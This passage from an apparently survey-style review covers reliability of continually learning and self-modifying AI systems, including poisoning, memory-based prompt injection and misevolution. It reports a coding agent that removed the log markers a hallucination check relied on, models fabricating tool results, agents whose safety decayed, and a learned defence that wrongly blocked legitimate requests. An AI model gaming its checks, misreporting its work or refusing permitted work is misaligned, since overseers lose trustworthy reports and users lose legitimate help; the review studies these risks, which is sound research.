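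A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 labelled images for training and 200 others for testing. The tasks did not become harder, and the network did not have to remember earlier ones, but its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as accurate as a simple linear model. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023).

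A second experiment shows that replay can prevent forgetting without preserving plasticity, the ability to learn. The researchers gave a network five new classes at a time from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and kept training it on all the old ones. This amounts to complete replay, and the network did no worse on early classes than on later ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended with 5% lower accuracy.

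Loss of plasticity can also occur in an unchanging environment. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. The only thing that had changed in the simulation was the robot's behaviour, which determined the data it learned from.

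In both kinds of experiment, many of the network's units had become inactive. Keeping the parameters small helped, and with a penalty on large ones, the image network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The researchers' own method, continual backpropagation, gave the best results. It occasionally resets the least-used units to random starting values. In the final layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it reset roughly one unit every 200 updates.

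These results are more encouraging than those for adaptation without labels, because a small change to training largely solved the problem. The networks, however, were small by current standards. In a test on scrambled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

### Language models that write their own training data

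*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a language model learns to produce its own updates. Given a passage of text, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. The researchers train the model on the self-edit and then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Self-edits that lead to the best answers become examples for training the model to write better ones. The model therefore learns how to update itself as well as what the passages contain, which brings SEAL close to self-modification.

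A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, while training on the model's first self-edits raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). A smaller model also learned through SEAL to choose its training settings for abstract visual puzzles, which raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings.

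SEAL did not prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Accuracy did not collapse, but the sequence had only eight updates, far fewer than in the experiments on image classifiers.

SEAL's questions also came with correct answers, an advantage that Tent lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions when no answers are available. Without some outside check, such a model could reward updates that reinforce its misreadings.

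*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work with a newer model. It defines a self-edit more broadly as any executable procedure by which a system changes its future self, which could include rewriting the software around the model. In practice the experiments restrict self-edits to training data and training settings, as SEAL did, because arbitrary changes are hard to evaluate. (The next section covers agents that change their memory, tools and code.)

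### Attackers who supply the data

All the failures described so far happened without an attacker. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from email, useless. In the two-cue example, poisoning needed a sixth of the data. A more focused version of the attack on SpamBayes stopped a victim from receiving particular messages.

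Test-time adaptation lets an attacker affect other people's results even sooner. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied systems that process images from several users in one batch. These systems compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the whole batch, so one user's image can change the prediction for another's. The researchers chose an unaltered image at random and added malicious images to its batch of 200 to try to make the model give it a particular wrong label. The table gives the range of attack success rates across six adaptation methods, as a percentage of batches.

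| Test set | 5% of batch malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 23–26 | 46–55 | 83–93 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 26–47 | 72–94 | About 100 |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99 | 100 | Not reported |

Recomputing only $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which held up well in the long runs, was the most vulnerable method in nearly every comparison. But the damage ends with the batch, whereas parameter updates can carry it into later batches.

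Monitoring overall accuracy might not reveal such an attack. In one version on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues kept the attack's success rate above 75% while reducing accuracy on the other images by only about two points. However, their attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see everyone else's images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that such access is unrealistic for a model that keeps changing. The success rates are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what most attackers could do.

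Defenders can filter suspicious inputs or limit the influence of any single input. Robust aggregation takes the second approach, for example by replacing an average with a median. Ten malicious values among 200 can move an average almost anywhere, but they can move the median only to about the 47th or 53rd percentile of the honest values.

Wu and colleagues limited the attacker's influence by blending the batch's statistics with those saved from training:

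$$\bar{\mu} = \tau \mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau) \mu_{\text{batch}}$$

They treated the variance in the same way. On ImageNet-C, a weight of $\tau = 0.6$ combined with an adversarially trained model reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 20% when a tenth of the batch was malicious. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, but an attack with a larger share of malicious images could still succeed. Raising $\tau$ to 1 would stop the batch from affecting $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the system would then no longer adapt them.

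Filtering has a similar limit, since an adaptive system is supposed to respond to unusual inputs. When the real images contained snow or fog, the researchers disguised their malicious images with artificial snow or fog, and the attack still succeeded in 64–84% of batches. A filter strict enough to reject the malicious images might also have rejected the real snowy or foggy images that the model needed to adapt to.

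### Decisions that change future data

A system's own decisions can distort its training data without any attacker, as in the earlier example of a lender whose applicants all began wearing Oxfords. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the distribution. Let $Q_\theta$ be the deployment distribution once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it helps to create:

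$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_\theta}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Ordinary retraining does not minimise this directly. It finds the best parameters for the data produced by the previous model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_{\theta_t}}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Whether the cycle settles down depends on how strongly people react. Suppose an app predicts a delay of $p$ minutes on a road, some drivers avoid it, and the actual delay is $30 - 0.5p$. If each new prediction equals the last actual delay, a first prediction of 30 leads to 15, 22.5, 18.75 and eventually 20, where prediction and outcome agree. If drivers react more strongly and the delay is $44 - 1.2p$, prediction and outcome would still agree at 20. But a first prediction of 22 leads to 17.6, 22.9 and 16.5, and the swings keep growing even though each update fits the latest data perfectly.

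The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions made reliable economic forecasts impossible, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Later scholars replied that an accurate forecast must exist if outcomes change continuously with predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, no matter how they influence the data, but also that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a lender might charge high interest to people it expects to default, and the extra cost might cause them to default. The lender's predictions would be accurate, so a gate that checked updates only for accuracy on recent data would approve an update that produced them.

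## Experiments on agents that change their own memory, tools and code

The systems in the last section changed mainly by updating their parameters. An agent built on a language model can also change by saving notes, writing tools or rewriting the program that runs it, often while the model's parameters stay fixed. In each case the agent attempts a task, receives feedback such as test results or a user's rating, revises its notes, tools or program, and then attempts the next task with the revised version.

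This is the recursion $S_{j+1} = u(S_j, \tau_j, r_j)$ from earlier, in which $u$ turns the record $\tau_j$ and the feedback $r_j$ into the next version of the system. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the designer's aim as choosing the update rule that gives the best total performance:

$$\max_{u} \sum_{j} v(\tau_j, r_j)$$

$v$ is the agent's score on task $j$. It usually measures only task performance, so this sum does not penalize an update for making the agent less safe.

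### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark scores.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a program around it, and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.

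To enter the archive, a new agent only has to run and still be able to edit code, so one that scores below its parent can stay and have descendants. This turned out to be useful, since the ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks in existing Python projects, included two drops in score.

The best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent made all the changes, and keeping only the latest agent also gave worse results. The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing it, or choosing the best of several attempts.

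Picking the agent with the highest score somewhat overstates its ability. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to develop it but 30.7% of the full benchmark, probably in part because the highest of many noisy scores tends to owe something to luck. Agents transferred unevenly to other tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the agent developed there, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. Changing the language model did less harm. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

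### Gaming the score

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the underlying model. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as reporting that tests had passed when it had not run them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

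One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers that the check relied on from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still invented tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was not hidden.

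This is one case with a 2024 model, but it shows how a gate can fail without an attacker. The selection step favours high scores, and the highest score went to an agent that had disabled the measurement. Better models may not solve the problem, since *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models game their measures in more sophisticated ways.

### Stronger systems

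Later coding agents start from much higher scores, presumably because the models inside them are better. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists Live-SWE-agent, which improved from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench by writing new tools while it works. MemCoder, which refines a memory of past code changes, improved from 68.4% to 77.8%. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained more, 30 points, but it had more room to improve. MemCoder cut its failures by about 30%, compared with 37.5% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

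Other work changes the improvement process itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure that proposes changes editable too. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test logs into instructions for the next change, and the agent could not alter it. This fixed step worked for coding because an agent that codes better can also edit itself better, but learning to write better poetry does not improve an agent's ability to edit itself.

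The new system roughly matched the original on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a persistent memory and performance tracking to its own improvement procedure. When the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure rather than the evolved task-solving code. People still fixed the language model, the tasks and the tests, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

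### Misevolution without an attacker

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that higher task scores do not show that an agent has stayed safe. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour, and they tested four ways it could happen.

The first route is through the model's parameters. The researchers compared published models before and after self-training, including Absolute-Zero models, which invent coding problems and learn by solving them. All of them became less safe on standard tests, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. This looks like the catastrophic forgetting described earlier, with refusal as the lost skill. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) similarly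 reports that refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps in models from three families.

Memory can have a similar effect while the parameters stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and saved general strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce any. The cause is uncertain, because any long block of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse.

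A separate test gave seven leading models a history of past customer interactions and their ratings. The models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. For example, a medical assistant offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the models made such harmful choices 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without the history. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the result shows that such histories can mislead the models, but not how often real ones would.

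They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that built its memory from its own interactions. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed. A single event was enough to cause this collapse, whereas self-training had reduced safety gradually.

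To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents pairs of similar tasks, so that an agent could build a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. In the detailed results, the rate of unsafe outcomes averaged 65.5% across eight models and reached 76% only for the worst, GPT-4o, although the paper's introduction gives the rate as over 76%. The average includes about 35% of cases in which the stored tool itself was vulnerable and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The researchers did not compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the figures do not show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

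Agents were also poor at judging tools made by others. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, even the best of six models refused to adopt only 7.3% of them. (This test does assume an attacker, though not one who targets a particular agent.)

The last route is the workflow, the sequence of steps an agent follows. An automatic search for better coding performance produced a workflow that makes three independent attempts and combines them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

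### How far the repairs worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each route. They gave the self-trained model more safety training and added cautionary instructions to the others, such as telling an agent to treat memories as references, not rules.

| Route and measure | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe responses | Above 62.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
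| Memory: harmful code requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: harmful choices based on past ratings | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Tools: malicious projects refused (Qwen3-235B) | Not applicable | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow: harmful code requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

None of the repairs restored the original level of safety. The instruction to check outside tools helped most, but judging it properly would also require knowing what share of harmless projects a more cautious agent rejects. The researchers proposed, but did not test, scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again at each reuse. The repairs they did test were quick first attempts, so their limited success is weak evidence that better repairs would fail.

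### Poisoned memory

A prompt injection that an agent saves to memory can affect later sessions without further action by the attacker. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, using two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same open model. They placed malicious content in material such as documents and emails, checked whether the agent saved it, and then started a new session with a related request.

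OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, the content influenced the later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Combining the two steps for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes saving more of what it reads and loading its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent chooses to. They conclude that the features that help an agent learn over long tasks also make it easier to poison.

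The explanation is plausible, but the two programs differ in other ways, and a larger study found a much smaller gap. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory software and language model. With built-in memory, the average attack success rate was 52% for OpenClaw and 53% for Hermes. Some of these attacks reached the agent as direct instructions, so a cautious policy about what to save to memory may have helped less.

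Across all 24 combinations, malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. Most of the protection came late, when an agent recalled the content but did not act on it. Agents asked to repair a poisoned memory removed the malicious content 86.3% of the time, but did so without losing useful memories only 56.1% of the time. No memory software was best in every setting. With GPT-5.5, one product allowed a clean repair in 93% of cases on OpenClaw and 24% on Hermes.

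The language model matters as well. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, ran the coding agent Claude Code with DeepSeek and Qwen models and got malicious rules into its memory in 66.9% of trials. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, used Claude Code with Anthropic's own models and Codex with OpenAI's. In early trials they found it hard to make these agents overwrite their memory files using outside content, so they planted the malicious rules themselves. Such rules might also get into memory if a user copied a configuration from the internet.

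Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never obeyed a planted rule to expose a secret key, but they installed an outdated package with known security flaws in 90% and 80% of trials respectively. Opus often recognised a suspicious rule, ignored it and left it in the file, where a weaker model might later follow it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule about the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, because the code it had already written made the rule look like normal practice. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

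Defences against prompt injection help only partly. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks containing obvious instructions but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining two of the filters on memory attacks improved them modestly. Huang and colleagues found that a protective instruction often stopped an agent from saving a malicious rule but did little once the rule was in memory.

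### A defence that learned to block legitimate work

Agents can also learn to defend themselves. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews what an agent has done, writes a security rule after each harmful episode and applies it to later tasks. Noor and Jiang (2026) showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that an attacker can exploit this process even if the defence correctly recognises the attack.

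In one experiment, a prompt injection made an agent add an outsider to a private workplace channel. SED correctly judged the episode harmful, but often wrote a rule against adding people in general instead of one against adding them on an outsider's instructions. Before the attack, an agent using a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The defence still blocked all 60 test injections, so testing only security would not have revealed the problem.

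The size of the effect varied between batches. In a second batch, 52% of legitimate requests succeeded, but every poisoned run in both batches refused at least one. Later harmless use raised success to about 60–65% without removing the rule. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks, such as hiding a useful rule among many others or forging evidence of harm, but all failed. The weakness came from how the defence generalised from a real attack. Even without an attacker, SED sometimes judged legitimate but sensitive actions harmful and wrote rules against them.

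The researchers tested two repairs. The first showed SED a similar legitimate request alongside the attack, which raised success from 52% to 82%. The second, a gate, generated eight legitimate requests, checked whether a proposed rule would block them, and sent overly broad rules back for rewriting. It raised success to 88%. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, the paired example did better than the gate, at 72% to 60%. The agent still refused some requests even when the rule was correctly worded, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

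The attack works only if the agent first follows the injection. Three newer models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. The study covers only one defence and mainly one type of request. However, Noor and Jiang cite similar results for another learning defence, Membrane. Poisoning barely changed the success rate of attacks on Membrane (2.1% to 2.5%) but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

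### Comparisons with agents that do not change

Many of these experiments compare an agent with its earlier version on one set of tests. To learn whether self-modification makes agents less reliable overall, researchers also need to test an unchanging agent under the same new conditions.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants. One copy of each agent could revise its instructions, memory or tools while doing ordinary tasks, and the other could not. Both copies then faced new tasks in which a habit that had been useful earlier might be unsafe, such as sharing full details with someone who needed only a few. The agents that could revise themselves completed more tasks in all but one setting, but in every setting they had safety failures on tasks that the unchanging agents handled safely.

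The test was biased towards finding such failures, because the researchers took safety tasks that the unchanging agent had passed and reworded them to look for cases where only the changing agent failed. This selection would produce some difference by chance alone. The researchers also used a language model to check whether each failure could be traced to a particular update, which makes a real effect more likely but does not show how often such failures occur in normal use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) avoids this kind of selection by giving agents with and without memory the same stream of ordinary emails. The agents without memory had consistently fewer safety violations.

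Other comparisons favour continued learning. *REINS* (2026) tests a driving planner that adds rules to its memory only after verifying them. When the researchers moved it to a new driving domain with its old memory, a frozen copy ended at 11.20% on the main failure measure, and a copy that kept learning ended at 6.21%. The improvement came from newly verified rules, since most of the old ones were not reusable. *MAGNET* (2026) found smaller benefits for agents that operate phone apps, where memory usually raised success rates under changed conditions by about one percentage point or less.

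These results are compatible. *REINS* measures performance in a domain where new rules can be checked, while *SEABench* tests for side effects that its agents' feedback did not cover. An agent could easily improve on the first kind of measure and get worse on the second.

Almost all of the experiments are short. SE-Agent's memory came from three rounds of work, and the customer-service simulation lasted 100 interactions. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) switched agents to different tasks and back. One method's score on a type of task it had handled before fell by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never recovered, while another's mostly recovered. However, each method was run only once. Several of Press and colleagues' image classifiers collapsed only in runs of millions of images, and nobody has yet tested self-modifying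 agents at anything near that scale.

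## Theorems about the reliability of a fixed model

Experiments show that models fail, but they rarely show whether a better method would have prevented the failure. Theorems can sometimes settle this. They show that some failures are unavoidable, because the available data lacks the information needed to prevent them, and that others should shrink with more data or larger models. These conclusions depend on assumptions, several of which are hard to check for real systems.

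### A bound on error after a shift

The best-known limit on how much worse a model can do under new conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model $f$ from a set $H$ of possible models, they proved that

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_H(P,Q) + \lambda$$

$R_P(f)$ is the error in training conditions, which developers can measure. The divergence $d_H$ describes how different the two sets of conditions look to the models in $H$. It compares how often two models disagree before and after the shift, for whichever pair shows the largest change:

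$$d_H(P,Q) = 2 \max_{h,h' \in H} \big| \Pr_P[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \big|$$

Developers can estimate this divergence without labels, because it depends on what the models answer and not on whether they are right. In practice they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence.

The last term is the combined error of the best joint model, meaning the one model in $H$ that does best across both sets of conditions:

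$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \, [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$$

The proof compares $f$ with this joint model. Under the new conditions, $f$ can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_H$ higher than it was under the old conditions. Under the old conditions, they could disagree only where at least one of them was wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

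The two-cue example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose $H$ contains only the spurious-cue rule and the stable-cue rule. They disagree in 23% of training cases and 44% of deployment cases, so half the divergence is 21 points. The best joint model is the stable-cue rule, whose errors of 20% in training and 20% in deployment add up to a $\lambda$ of 40 points. The bound on deployment error is $5 + 21 + 40 = 66\%$ for the spurious-cue rule, whose true error is 40%, and $20 + 21 + 40 = 81\%$ for the stable-cue rule, whose true error is 20%. Both bounds are correct, but neither guarantees anything better than guessing, and they rank the two rules in the wrong order.

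Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which developers usually lack, as *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) points out. If someone reversed every label in deployment, as in the earlier cats and dogs example, the divergence would still contribute 21 points, but $\lambda$ would rise from 40 to 65 points. Ben-David and colleagues explain that they assume no particular relation between the two distributions, so they can bound a model's error only relative to the best joint model's.

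Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by learning features that look the same in both places. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this may not be enough if no model does well in both. It can also do harm, according to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018). Suppose 40% of a clinic's coughing patients have flu in January and 10% in July. If a model's features make the two months look identical, it must diagnose flu equally often in both. A model that is perfect in January will then diagnose flu in 40% of July's patients, so it will misdiagnose at least 30% of all the patients that month.

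The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. The allowance depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the models in $H$ can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance is about 21, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. So for large networks, the theorem is more useful for showing what information is missing than for calculating an error rate.

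### Moving a little probability onto the failures

A simpler argument applies to any model that fails at anything. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) takes a distribution of tasks $P$, picks one task the model fails, and moves a share $\eta$ of the probability onto it:

$$P' = (1-\eta)\,P + \eta \cdot (\text{the failing task})$$

If the model failed a share $q$ of the original tasks, it now fails a share $q + \eta(1-q)$. With $q = 1\%$ and $\eta = 5\%$, the failure rate rises to about 6%. The shift is small in total variation distance, which is at most 5% here. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks.

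Majumdar overstates the theorem in concluding that arbitrarily small shifts can make a system lose its claim to general competence, because the theorem requires the shift's total variation $\eta$ to be larger than the share of failures the definition allows. Such a shift can raise the failure rate by at most $\eta$, so a system stays within its limit if the gap between its actual and allowed failure rates is at least $\eta$. For example, a system that fails 1% of tasks and is allowed to fail 5% stays within its limit under every shift smaller than 4%.

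The argument applies to any imperfect system, including a doctor who would misdiagnose one particular patient, so it is little help in understanding learned models. It also provides no way to tell which shifts are likely, and an equally small shift towards tasks the model handles well would lower the failure rate. Total variation is also a poor guide to harm. If every photograph became slightly brighter, the distance could be close to its maximum of 100%, yet most classifiers would perform almost as well as before.

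The construction does describe an attacker quite well. Someone who supplies 5% of a system's tasks and knows one it fails can submit that task every time. The adversaries that beat KataGo did something similar, but they influenced every game.

### An example in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where no method could avoid this. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each only slightly related to the label, with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

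A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ and leaves the mean at $0.03y$, which is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

Now let an attacker move every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the feature's ordinary variation. Moving all the weak features against the label changes their mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. Their average is now centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from $+1$ into $-1$, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

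Combining the features cleverly does not avoid the conflict. After the attack, a positive case whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered negative case whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind of case is 19 times as common as the second (95% against 5%), so each clean error a classifier accepts can gain it at most 19 correct answers under attack. This leads to Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, in which $p$ is the strong feature's accuracy:

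$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

With $p = 0.95$, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and any classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. These limits hold even with unlimited training data.

The example assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, that the remaining information is spread thinly over many weak features, and that the attacker can move each weak feature by at least twice its mean. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the attacker could move each feature by at most 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier would still be 97.7% accurate under attack.

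The theorem also requires the model to resist every permitted change. If the attacker's 10,000 changes had random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and accuracy would stay at 99.9%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problem, a model can resist most changes instead of all of them while losing almost no accuracy and needing no extra data. That would suit random sensor noise, but an attacker will look for the changes that the model doesn't resist.

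### Whether real images behave this way

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. The other datasets gave similar results once they excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

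They then proved that if any two possible members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate under every change of size up to $r$. An altered input is at most $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least $r$ from every other class, so no other class is nearer.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only the images in the datasets. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' example would also look widely separated, because two cases drawn from it differ in 10,000 noisy features, and the largest of those differences would almost certainly exceed 3, which is 50 times the attacker's limit. Yet no classifier could be both very accurate and robust on the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect results on the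 full distribution, but think it reasonable to expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets.

Their experiments provide separate evidence that training methods are partly at fault. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. On photographs of house numbers, the researchers added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one training method, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. This joint rise is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between the two, but these networks may have been too far from the limit for a conflict to appear. The accuracy losses that Bunzel measured could result from the training methods or from such a conflict.

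More recent work shows that the conflict is limited when attacks are small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared how the most accurate classifier and the most robust one draw the boundary between two classes. If the classifiers can take any shape, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit, or to $\epsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth. This is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because their attacker is strong enough to make one class look like the other.

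In the finite-data version of this result, the number of examples required grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2d}$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10 dimensions, that is about $10^{20}$ examples. Even a small image has thousands of dimensions, so an accurate and robust classifier may exist, but the theorem gives no realistic way to find it.

### How much more data robustness needs

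Robustness can require more data even where it doesn't conflict with accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points in $d$ dimensions that follow a bell curve in each dimension around opposite centres. They set the spread so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. Learning one that is 99% accurate under attack requires a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$. With far fewer examples, no learning algorithm does much better under attack than random guessing.

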